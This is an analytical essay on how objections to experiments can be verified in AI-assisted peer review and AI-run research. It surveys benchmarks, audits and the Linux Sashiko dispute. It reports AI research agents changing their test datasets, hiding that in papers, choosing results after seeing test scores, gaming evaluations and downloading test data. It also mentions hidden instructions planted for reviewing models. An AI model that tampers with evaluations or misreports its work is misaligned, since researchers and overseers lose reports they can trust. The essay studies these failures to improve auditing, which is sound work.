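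Even trained people who have been shown an intended flaw sometimes doubt that it is real or consequential. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from prominent machine-learning papers and had a language model insert one methodological flaw into each. People with graduate training compared the two versions, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. They rejected 44 of the 210 pairs or called them ambiguous. In most of these, they agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse. They saw a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a concern whose severity depended on something the design didn't state.

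The sample contained many hard cases, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full benchmark is valid. Still, a reviewer who objects to a design in a disputed pair could not write an assertion that everyone would accept.

Of the 1,858 inserted flaws, 20.5% were confounded comparisons and only 2.8% were data leakage, the easiest flaw to turn into a runnable check. These shares reflect which flaws a language model inserted, so they don't show how often researchers make each mistake.

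Models are also unreliable judges of such designs. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder design in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Reviewers normally see only one design, however, and when Opus 5 scored each design separately, it gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, so accuracy on an unfiltered set would be higher.

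The models often noticed the relevant issue and then excused it. In one case, a model preferred the altered design because that design openly disclosed that its captions leaked information about the answers. In another case, a model favoured the altered version because it followed common practice. *SoundnessBench* (2026) similarly found that models caught severe flaws that researchers had inserted into research proposals, but were too lenient with subtler flaws that occurred naturally.

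### A leakage check with planted noise

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran the main experiment on flaws in AI-run research, reported in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from a task description to a finished paper. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a program must classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

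They examined four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics and selecting results after seeing the test scores. For leakage, they built a check with a clear oracle. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. If x is the share of flipped labels and a is a classifier's accuracy on the true labels, its expected measured accuracy is

a(1 − x) + (1 − a)x

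If a fraction x of the test labels is flipped, and x is below one half, expected accuracy on those labels can't exceed 1 − x. With 20% of labels flipped, a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly scores 80%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 77%. Nothing in the sequences predicts which labels are wrong, so a score well above 80% means the system used the test labels or was evaluated on a different test.

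Six of the 40 runs scored above the limit, and in all six the system had changed the dataset it was tested on. One was an Agent Laboratory run that scored 71% against a limit of 70% after using only part of the dataset. The other five were runs of The AI Scientist v2, which had shrunk the dataset or generated its own, and three of them scored 100%. Luo and colleagues found no case of training on the test data, but some of the finished papers concealed that the dataset had been changed.

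A reviewer who relied on the threshold alone would therefore have raised six false objections about leakage, each close to a real flaw. Someone had to read the code to find the true cause. A score can also pass the threshold by chance when the test set is small. If Agent Laboratory's subset had 1,000 examples, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and 71% would be unremarkable.

The check can also miss flaws. In one run, Agent Laboratory replaced the data with a synthetic set and passed because its score of 66% was below the 70% limit. A leak that raised a weak classifier's score from 60% to 70% would also pass if the limit were 80%. Somebody also has to plant the noise before the experiment starts, so a reviewer who receives a finished paper can't use this method.

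### Choices that show up only over many runs

Luo and colleagues could detect the other flaws only by making the systems repeat a choice many times. To test benchmark selection, they asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets, which spanned five levels of difficulty. When the list included the best known score on each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

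A reviewer can't tell from a single paper that uses four easy datasets whether the choice was biased, because the researchers may have had good reasons for it. The bias lies in the process that selected the datasets, and Luo and colleagues needed 1,000 attempts per condition to measure it.

The metric test had a similar outcome. It used two equally justified accuracy measures, with noise arranged so that one would look better than the other. The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately reported the more favorable one. But Agent Laboratory reported only the first-listed measure in all 20 runs with one ordering, and usually reported both when the order was reversed.

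The test for selection after the fact comes closest to a runnable check. Each system scores several candidate experiments and continues with the most promising. Luo and colleagues assembled sets of five candidates whose training, validation and test results ranked them in the same order, then reversed the test results and left the others unchanged. A system that selects by validation results, as it should, would make the same choices after the reversal.

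The systems' choices changed when the test results changed. The AI Scientist v2 had picked the candidate with the best validation results 82% of the time, and this fell to 31.5%. It had never picked the worst candidate, but now did so 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking the best candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The rule that changing the test results must not change the choice resembles the one behind the shuffled test labels in the leakage example. The check works here because an AI system will make the same decision 200 times on request, which a human research team won't.

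### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find these flaws in finished projects. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. They gave the auditor, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from May 2025, either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. The false-positive rate below is the share of projects without the flaw that the auditor flagged.

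| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False positives, paper alone | False positives, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. Adding logs and code helped with every flaw, but it did not reduce false alarms about selection after the fact. The improvement on that flaw came entirely from catching 67% of the flawed projects, up from 32%. If 10 of 100 projects had this flaw, the auditor with logs and code would correctly flag about 7 and wrongly flag about 24.

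The auditor's false-alarm rates fit the sorting of flaws by condition. There is an agreed rule for identifying leakage, and the auditor raised the fewest false alarms there. Logs show which benchmarks a system chose but not whether they were appropriate, and the auditor wrongly flagged 42% of the sound choices.

A less interesting explanation, however, is that the test-data leaks were blatant and so probably easier to find than natural ones. Neither system had leaked test data on its own, so the researchers altered the code to put the test set into the training data and changed the logs to match. They also inserted cases of metric misuse. The auditor had a description of the one flaw to look for, which an ordinary reviewer would not have. It read the logs and code but ran nothing, so the experiment tests grounded critiques, not executable ones.

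Reviewers can sometimes detect data leakage from the paper alone. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes a single case in which several models read a publication reporting nearly perfect gesture-recognition accuracy and spotted that the same people probably appeared in both the training and the test data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI reviewer suspected leakage, but the manuscript didn't contain enough information to confirm it or rule it out. An expert who checked the code confirmed that test data had helped to generate extra training links, and found a second bug that the AI reviewer had missed.

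### Newer audits of AI-run research

Auditors have improved since Luo and colleagues' experiment. For *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 AI researchers to mark violations of research integrity in the records of 60 agent runs, which averaged about 800 steps. In their system, GLM-5.3 reads the record piece by piece and proposes violations, then GPT-5.6 Sol checks each proposal and searches for omissions. The system's precision was 87.1% and its recall was 83.3%.

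Recall fell by 28.9 percentage points on the same records when the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna served as the second model. Siow and colleagues still recommend human review when the stakes are high.

In a smaller test in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families flagged all five runs in which an agent was known to have gamed its evaluation and none of 40 other runs. Five cases are too few to estimate recall, since an auditor that catches 60% of such cases would catch all five about 8% of the time.

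How an AI system organises its records also matters. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) took 50 claims from each of three AI research systems and altered half of them to make the results look better. The first system was their own, which stores every query, result and code version in a linked structure. The second was Kosmos, which Edison Scientific built to analyse datasets and literature without supervision. The third was a general coding agent that left its files in an ordinary folder.

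With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, F1 was 0.965 on the linked records and lower on the other two. When the auditor had only the reports, F1 was between 0.135 and 0.315. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed the deletion. The evidence was in the folder but spread over several experiments, and an auditor had to notice that a sentence was missing.

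Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors inserted in a paper. The four with an audit agent and the full records found 3.5 each on average, while the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The gap is large, though the groups are tiny. In another case, an auditor traced suspicious predictions to the agent's download of the test data. The researchers returned to an earlier saved state, blocked such downloads and repeated the work from there.

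All of these inserted errors contradict the record, so Queen and colleagues caution that their scores don't measure whether the science is correct. Such contradictions seem common in papers by AI agents. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), annotators found 53 unsupported numerical claims, 47 of which used a real number from a different run, metric or experiment. A program could find many such mistakes by comparing each number with the log entry it is supposed to come from.

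### Turning a suspicion into a run

Even when a flaw doesn't meet all four conditions, a reviewer can often test part of the objection. For example, the reviewer can test a suspected confound with an ablation, a rerun that changes only one factor. Suppose a new module raises accuracy from 80% to 83%, but the new model also trained for twice as long. The reviewer can train the old model for the longer time, after writing down that a score of at least 82.5% would mean the extra training explains the gain and a score below 80.5% would mean it doesn't.

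Without the written prediction, either side could claim a result of 81.5% as support, since the reviewer could call half the gain spurious and the author could call half of it genuine. Even with a prediction, somebody must judge which factors are worth testing, because ruling out training time as an explanation doesn't rule out a difference in data or tuning.

Two factors can also interact, and then there is no single answer to how much each contributed. In Mahmud's test of hardware reviewers, for example, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 7.9 points without the instruction to trace the circuit and by 14.5 points with it.

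A reviewer can check a missing-baseline objection by running the baseline. If the baseline beats the new method under the same conditions, the objection is proved. If it loses, the reviewer may have set it up badly, since agents often fail to rebuild a method from its description. Someone must also decide which baseline is a fair comparison and how much to tune it. In the earlier example with 20 equally good variants, a method that gets 20 tries gains about 0.75 points by luck over a baseline that gets one. Giving both the same number of tries removes that advantage, but one may need more tuning than the other to work well.

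Rerunning an experiment with new seeds can sometimes reveal a score inflated by unreported trials. If the 20 variants differed only in their seeds, the new runs would average about 0.75 points below the published score. But a team that ran the experiment once and got lucky would leave the same gap, so the reruns can show that the score is too high without showing that anyone hid results. If the published variant happened to suit the test examples, new seeds would not remove that luck, and the reviewer would need new test data.

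When a training run costs too much to repeat, the reviewer can train a smaller model or use a fraction of the data. The result may not hold at full size, so the reader must judge whether it would.

An objection to a metric is harder to turn into a runnable check, but a reviewer can sometimes show that the metric ignores the quality in question. For example, a paper might claim that its chatbot helps patients understand a diagnosis, and measure this with a standard reading-level formula, which counts words per sentence and syllables per word. If the reviewer shuffles the words within each sentence, the text becomes gibberish but the score stays the same, which proves that the formula can't detect incomprehensible text. An author could reply that the chatbot never writes gibberish, and that among well-formed answers a lower reading level does help patients. Only a study with patients could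 settle that. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks as evidence that high scores can come from how a benchmark measures, so the problem is not confined to odd cases.

A reviewer can check a claim that goes beyond its data by testing it in one new setting. If a method tested only on news is said to work on "all text", a failure on legal contracts would show that the claim is false as written. If the method succeeds, the evidence covers news and contracts, but the reader still has to judge whether it works on other kinds of text.

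### A worked case from radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) turned three of Kosmos's hypotheses into runnable checks. Kosmos had proposed that certain genes predict how cells or patients respond to radiation. Because a correlation between genes and outcomes can arise by chance, they compared each proposed gene or gene set with thousands of random ones from the same data.

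The clearest success was the gene CDO1, whose activity correlated with one part of the radiation response at r = 0.70 across 16 cell lines. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well. The correlation for OGT, a second gene in the same hypothesis, was 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes did as well.

Another hypothesis concerned five DNA-repair genes, and the data covered only four cell lines. The correlation was −0.40, and 75.6% of random sets of five genes had one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but "not supported" is fairer, because four cell lines can hardly refute it. If the lines fell in a random order, a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction would occur 75% of the time. Even a perfect correlation would occur 8.3% of the time, so no result from this test could have passed the usual 5% threshold.

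The third hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes would predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. Only 1.7% of random gene sets ranked patients by risk as well as this set did, but 37.4% did as well on the size of the difference in risk. The two measures came from the same patients and genes but supported different conclusions, and Nusrat and Nusrat classified the result as uncertain.

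The runs cost almost nothing, and they distinguished a promising gene from an unremarkable one. But people had to choose the measure and decide to compare against random genes. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that genes in the same biological pathway are not independent, so a comparison set that accounted for those links might give different percentages. A reviewer who picked the measure after seeing both results could have reached either conclusion about the 12 genes.

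### Would better logs and cheaper computing be enough?

One could object that most of these obstacles are temporary. AI systems can log every step they take, which should expose unreported trials and misreported numbers. If computing gets cheaper, reviewers can afford more baselines, ablations and full training runs.

For AI-run research, the evidence partly supports this view. Siow and colleagues applied their auditor to 300 runs by current agents and found 3,964 violations. Manipulated reporting and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of them, which an auditor can often detect by comparing the report with the record. When the auditor sent its findings to the agents while they were still working, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. Most of that drop was in citation and reporting violations.

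However, the survey warns that releasing artefacts doesn't by itself expose leakage, variation between seeds or unreported tuning. Somebody still has to search the logs or run more seeds. A log also leaves out any work done outside the system it records. If a researcher tries 30 settings on a laptop and gives the agent the best one, the agent's log won't include those trials, even if it is a complete record of what the agent did.

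The more serious difficulty is that a claim can be fully traceable and still wrong. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system that links every statement in its reports to the code or the publication behind it. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one by their own analysis or a literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The paper gives only percentages, but they match these counts:

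| Type of statement | Supported | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate when it combined results into an interpretation, and rerunning an analysis is also least useful for checking these statements. The evaluation included only 19 of them, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%, and newer systems may do better. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy mainly to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The evaluators also noted that it made excessively strong claims. Readers can follow a link to the analysis to see where an interpretation came from, but Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that reliably judges whether a claim is accurate,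 new and important.

In one example from Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos analysed chemical levels in the brains of cooled mice. Levels of the building blocks of DNA and RNA had shifted in a way that suggested the cells were recycling old material. To rule out the alternative, that the cells were making more from scratch, Kosmos tested whether the products rose and fell with the raw materials. It found no strong relationship and concluded in favour of recycling. Rerunning that calculation would give the same answer without exposing the flaw, because the dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, while the conclusion concerns how fast the cells were making it. Mitchener and colleagues say the question can only be settled with measurements over time, which nobody had made.

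## What should be done with an objection that has no runnable proof?

Many true objections have no runnable proof, either because the reviewer failed to build one or because there is nothing to run. A project can discard such an objection, rank it below proven ones, or pass it to the author as a question.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 objections were true, and about 43 came with something accepted as a witness. Of the other 57, about 19 were true and 38 false.

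| Rule | Workload | Flaws that can't be run |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | The reader checks 43 objections | The reader never hears of them |
| Lower rank | The reader checks 43, then as many of the other 57 as time allows | They survive if the reader gets that far |
| Ask the author | The reader checks 43 and reads the author's answers to 57 questions | They survive, but the author judges them first |

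If checking an objection takes 15 minutes, discarding those without a runnable proof saves the reader about 14 hours but loses 19 true objections. The lost objections disproportionately concern flaws such as a missing control or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, which rarely come with a runnable proof even when they are real.

Ranking the objections saves no time if the reader still checks every one. With the time estimates used earlier, the unproven objections are worth checking only if finding a true one saves more than about 66 minutes. The reader should therefore start with those that would do the most damage if true, such as a doubt about the main conclusion. This requires a sensible ranking by severity, but respondents at the AAAI-26 conference thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues.

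An author can answer a question faster because they already know the work. If each answer takes 5 minutes, 57 questions take under 5 hours. But the reviewer can add another question with almost no effort, so without a limit the author's workload can grow quickly. Authors also have a reason to dismiss valid questions, so someone else has to read the answers.

Yue and colleagues' FactReview shows how the question rule can work. Besides "Supported" and "Flawed", it has the label "Questioned" for doubts that a submission's authors could answer. It also has "Unverified", which keeps a failed or impossible run from counting as proof against them. But "Unverified" gives the authors nothing specific to answer, so an editor must still decide whether to ask for more evidence.

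### The case for putting verification first

In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, Lei You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) argue that conferences and journals should use language models to run checks that people can inspect. They oppose training models to imitate human reviews or predict reviewers' scores.

Their argument rests on a simple mathematical model. Reviewers can verify only a share q of the claims they receive:

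q = min(1, B / (R × C))

B is the capacity for checking, R the number of claims, and C the cost of decisive evidence for one claim. When reviewers can't verify a claim, they fall back on cheaper signs of quality, such as a small benchmark gain or technical-looking prose, and this adds error to the score. Let r be the variance of that error divided by the variance in the papers' true value. The correlation between score and true value is then

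ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

If r is 5 and reviewers verify half of the claims, the correlation is 0.67. If the number of claims doubles and capacity stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.51.

The formula gives every paper a blend of a verified and an unverified score. But the model's stated assumption is that reviewers verify a paper with probability q and otherwise don't verify it. Under that assumption, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the two correlations become 0.53 and 0.46. More checking still helps, but partial checking helps less than the published formula implies.

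Authors in the model divide their effort between sound work and making the paper look good. Looking good helps only when nobody checks, so its return is (1 − q) × γ, where q is the probability of a check and γ measures how much appearances raise an unverified score. If this exceeds the return on even the first bit of sound work, an author gains most by doing no sound work. Lei You and colleagues suggest ways to measure these quantities but don't report measurements from any conference or journal, so the model shows how peer review could fail without establishing that it is failing.

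One of their examples is a paper that reports a 0.5% gain on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A model that imitates reviewers might praise the novelty and complain about missing citations. A verification-first tool would rerun the experiment with several seeds and different settings to check whether the gain holds.

They answer three opposing views:

- Human reviews are the best guide available, because nobody can observe scientific truth at the time of review. They reply that overstretched people wrote those reviews, so a model trained on them learns the same shortcuts.
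- Language models should stay out of peer review, because of confidentiality, hidden bias and the risk of empty ritual. They reply that the number of claims is growing faster than human reviewers' capacity, so abstaining would leave more claims unchecked.
- The main problem is bias and inconsistency, not a lack of verification. They reply that decisive evidence leaves less room for bias.

The second reply doesn't address confidentiality, and it assumes that the machines' checks are good enough to add capacity. The third reply works only where decisive evidence exists. When there is none, as when reviewers argue about whether a baseline was fair, a famous author may still get the benefit of the doubt.

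Lei You and colleagues don't propose discarding unproven objections. They expect people to weigh the evidence, and they think human reviews contain useful information about each paper. They also warn that expensive checks could disadvantage poorer research groups, and that verification can look rigorous without being rigorous. In a 2024 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, authors could satisfy a language-model checklist assistant with made-up justifications.

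### Code-first peer review

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes that authors submit runnable artefacts before anyone reviews a polished paper. The submission contains the code, data, software environment, experiment scripts and baselines, along with a short list of claims. For each claim, the author names the supporting script, the metric, the baselines and the expected direction of the result.

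The conference or journal then does the rest:

1. It builds the environment and records any repairs.
2. It inspects the code for problems such as leakage or results typed in by hand.
3. It runs the experiments within a fixed budget and extracts the results.
4. It matches each claim to the evidence and generates a summary, in which every important empirical statement links to its source, such as a command, log or output file.
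5. Human reviewers read the summary and the evidence, and decide.

Authors can't edit the summary, but they can reply to the reviewers. They can also correct the code or the list of claims, which triggers a new run.

Chen illustrates this with an invented paper about scheduling network traffic.

| Claim | What the system finds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler reduces long delays under bursty traffic | The script runs with five seeds, on synthetic traffic only | Scoped |
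| It preserves throughput when packets are lost | Three seeds, and one baseline fails at 40% loss | Partial |
| It works in real 5G networks | No script, field data or hardware test | Unsupported |

A reviewer can object to the 5G claim without a failing test, because the authors had to name their evidence and named none. Conclusions that go beyond the data are hard to refute by running code, but this requirement exposes them as claims listed without evidence. It works only for claims the authors choose to list, and it doesn't reveal a missing baseline, because the reviewer has to know that a stronger scheduler exists.

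Nobody has deployed this system, and Chen admits that the software may misread code, fail to build the right environment or report a bug that isn't there. Authors therefore need a right to appeal by pointing to the file, log or setting that shows the software was wrong. If the appeal succeeds, the system regenerates the summary and records the change.

Model updates are also a problem because a new version may give the same claim a different status. Chen suggests recording the version, testing each version on a fixed set of cases and using several models as judges. Even so, an author whose claim drops from "Partial" to "Unsupported" after an update has no mistake to correct.

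Authors might write code that behaves differently when it detects a review, or hide instructions to the reviewing model in their files. Chen cites a report of 18 manuscripts with such instructions. Large experiments may cost too much to rerun in full, and theoretical or qualitative work may be at a disadvantage because its evidence isn't mainly computational.

Chen is cautious about agents partly because of an older result, in which the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench. An agent has since solved every task in the revised version. But the best result was only 41% on the RECLAIM papers, which nobody had checked beforehand for working code, so wrong verdicts remain a serious risk.

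### Why a strict rule could backfire

If a project discards every objection without a runnable proof, reviewers will probably look for whatever is easiest to prove. Agents in PROBE already favoured bugs that a single input could expose. Lei You and colleagues want tools to choose checks by how much they improve the match between score and true value, minus the resources they use. A quick test of a trivial point would then rank low. But nobody can observe the true value directly, so the tool's builders must estimate it. Their other suggestion, which is easier to apply, is for each author to name one main claim and a plan for verifying it, and for reviewers to check that claim first.

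A strict rule also rewards authors who withhold their artefacts. Only 28 of the 300 papers in FactReview's evaluation came with code. If reviewers could raise only executable objections, the other 272 papers would have faced few. Chen would require artefacts at submission, while Lei You and colleagues would screen papers for them before a full review. Some authors have good reasons for not releasing everything, such as private data or special hardware. Chen would let them use a secure facility or have an independent party run the experiment.

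The most serious objections may be conceptual. In the study of cooled mice that Kosmos analysed, a rerun would have reproduced the calculation exactly, but the data still couldn't answer the question. Chen accepts that code can't settle whether a simplified model is acceptable or a problem is important, and leaves such judgements to people. That is sensible, but it gives up the strict rule of discarding every objection that has no runnable proof. The strict rule makes sense only where code can demonstrate almost every serious flaw.

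### Reproducers in vulnerability reports

Security comes close to meeting this condition, because an attacker has to make the attack work. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires every security report to include a reproducer, which is a way to trigger the problem and confirm it. The reasoning is that an issue nobody can reproduce can't be exploited, so it isn't a security bug. The same argument fails for experiments, because a missing control weakens a study even if nobody can demonstrate the effect.

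The kernel's rules for AI-assisted reports are slightly softer. The reporter should have the tool produce a reproducer and test it thoroughly. Without a working reproducer, the report's validity "should be seriously questioned", and maintainers may ignore it. Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, drawing on a maintainer's experience rather than measurements, explains that unverified reports waste maintainers' time, while reports are typically good enough when the reporter has verified both the bug and the fix.

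Reporters who used AI must not publish the reproducer. They say that one exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately. The kernel's security team treats bugs found with AI as public because it has found that several researchers often discover the same one on the same day. A published reproducer could help attackers exploit the bug.

The quality of reports can change quickly, as it did for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May 2025, its founder Daniel Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that he would ban anyone who sent AI-written junk. He wrote that the project had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

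The junk reports continued, and curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026. In March it returned to HackerOne, a platform for security reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem after the return. He later added in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports were typically accurate and often came with good reproducers. Reproducers used to be complicated for reporters to build, but now they take "a prompt or two".

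We can't credit this improvement to a rule about reproducers. The May 2025 measures concerned disclosure and bans, and rewards ended around the time better models arrived, so the effects of those two changes are hard to separate.

A strict rule can remove false reports, but it does not reduce the work of handling true ones. Better reports did not reduce the workload at curl. By late May 2026, the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on these reports. For each one, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, and write a fix and often a public advisory.

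A reviewer's own "confirmed" label does not replace these steps. When somebody scanned curl with Anthropic's model Mythos, the model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his team spent hours on them and found that one was a low-severity vulnerability and another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

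### The Linux dispute over Sashiko

In 2026, Linux developers argued about how authors should respond to a reviewer that is often wrong. In March, Roman Gushchin and his colleagues introduced Sashiko, an agent that reviews proposed changes to the kernel. Andrew Morton, who oversees the memory-management code, soon made the question rule compulsory in effect by announcing that he would not accept a change until its author had resolved or "convincingly refuted" every question from Sashiko.

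Falcato (2026) objected on the mailing list that the project didn't even require expert human reviewers to approve a change. He wanted Sashiko to stay optional unless it became better than the maintainers. Morton (2026) disputed the first point, saying very little unreviewed code got in. He added that a 50% hit rate was high enough to justify checking the output, and that merging less code would be worthwhile if it had fewer bugs.

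Morton then counted the replies to emails in which he had passed on Sashiko's findings. In 22 cases, the author agreed that the change needed alterations. In two cases it needed none, one case was unclear, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Stoakes (2026), who also reviews this code, replied that the 22 cases were about 63% of the emails, if ten unanswered ones were included. He added that an email counted as a success if even one of its comments was right. In Stoakes's experience, about half of the individual comments were valid.

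Both men's figures can be true. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If each comment independently has a 50% chance of being valid, 75% of reviews with two comments and 88% of those with three will contain at least one valid comment. Morton's 22 out of 25 clear or unclear replies is also 88%.

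In 19% of the reviews, Sashiko reported bugs that predated the author's change, which took up an average of 28% of such a review. These reports may well be true, but they also add to the author's work, because the author has to deal with somebody else's bug. The analysis sorted findings by the reviews' wording and didn't test whether they were correct.

Stoakes worried that newcomers would keep rewriting sound code to satisfy invented problems. He also noted that a second run often produces new comments, so an author might never finish answering. He proposed the lower-rank rule: the maintainers of each area would decide how to use Sashiko, consider only potentially serious bugs, and drop a point if checking it would take too long. Gushchin, in his exchange with Stoakes (2026), had similarly suggested sending every finding to the author but copying in maintainers only when the concern was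 serious. He also said that instructions designed to avoid false positives had made reviewers miss real bugs.

Readers of LWN, a Linux news site, argued about whether a false alarm from a machine is worse than one from a person. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) wrote that human reviewers raise false positives too, but "we just call them questions". pm215 (2026) replied that answering a person teaches that person something, while answering a tool is wasted effort. He cited the makers of Coverity, an older bug-finding tool, who considered more than 30% false positives definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. pbonzini countered that a false alarm can still show where the code needs a clearer comment, and that a higher rate is acceptable from a tool that can interpret more of the code.

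Another reader, Paf (2026), noted in *False positive identification rate* that Sashiko had caught about half of the bugs in a test on changes that developers had merged and later had to fix. A fourth reader, iabervon, replied that the test did not measure bugs that authors introduce while responding to convincing but false comments.

By May, the developers disagreed about Sashiko's error rate. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimated that roughly 80% to 90% of its findings were false positives, while Guenter Roeck said that 80% to 90% of those he had seen were true. Neither published a count. They may have seen findings from different parts of the kernel, since Gushchin had said that Sashiko's instructions covered some areas much better than others.

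Using the invented costs given at the start, Kozlowski would lose 11 to 18 minutes per finding and Roeck would gain 31 to 38, so a single rule for the whole kernel would suit one of them badly. At Stoakes's 50%, each finding would save 10 minutes on average, which supports Morton's view that checking is worthwhile. However, most of the savings go to users and to whoever would have had to repair the bug later, rather than to the people who do the checking.

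Laurent Pinchart, another developer in the May discussion, opposed forcing authors to act on automated reviews. He accepted poor reviews from beginners because beginners improve with feedback, whereas a bot doesn't learn from the exchange. He thought maintainers who find automated reviews useful should be free to act on them.

In July, Morton (2026) accepted two of Stoakes's fixes into a tree for new changes and linked to a Sashiko review of them. He asked whether he should "be worried about" it.
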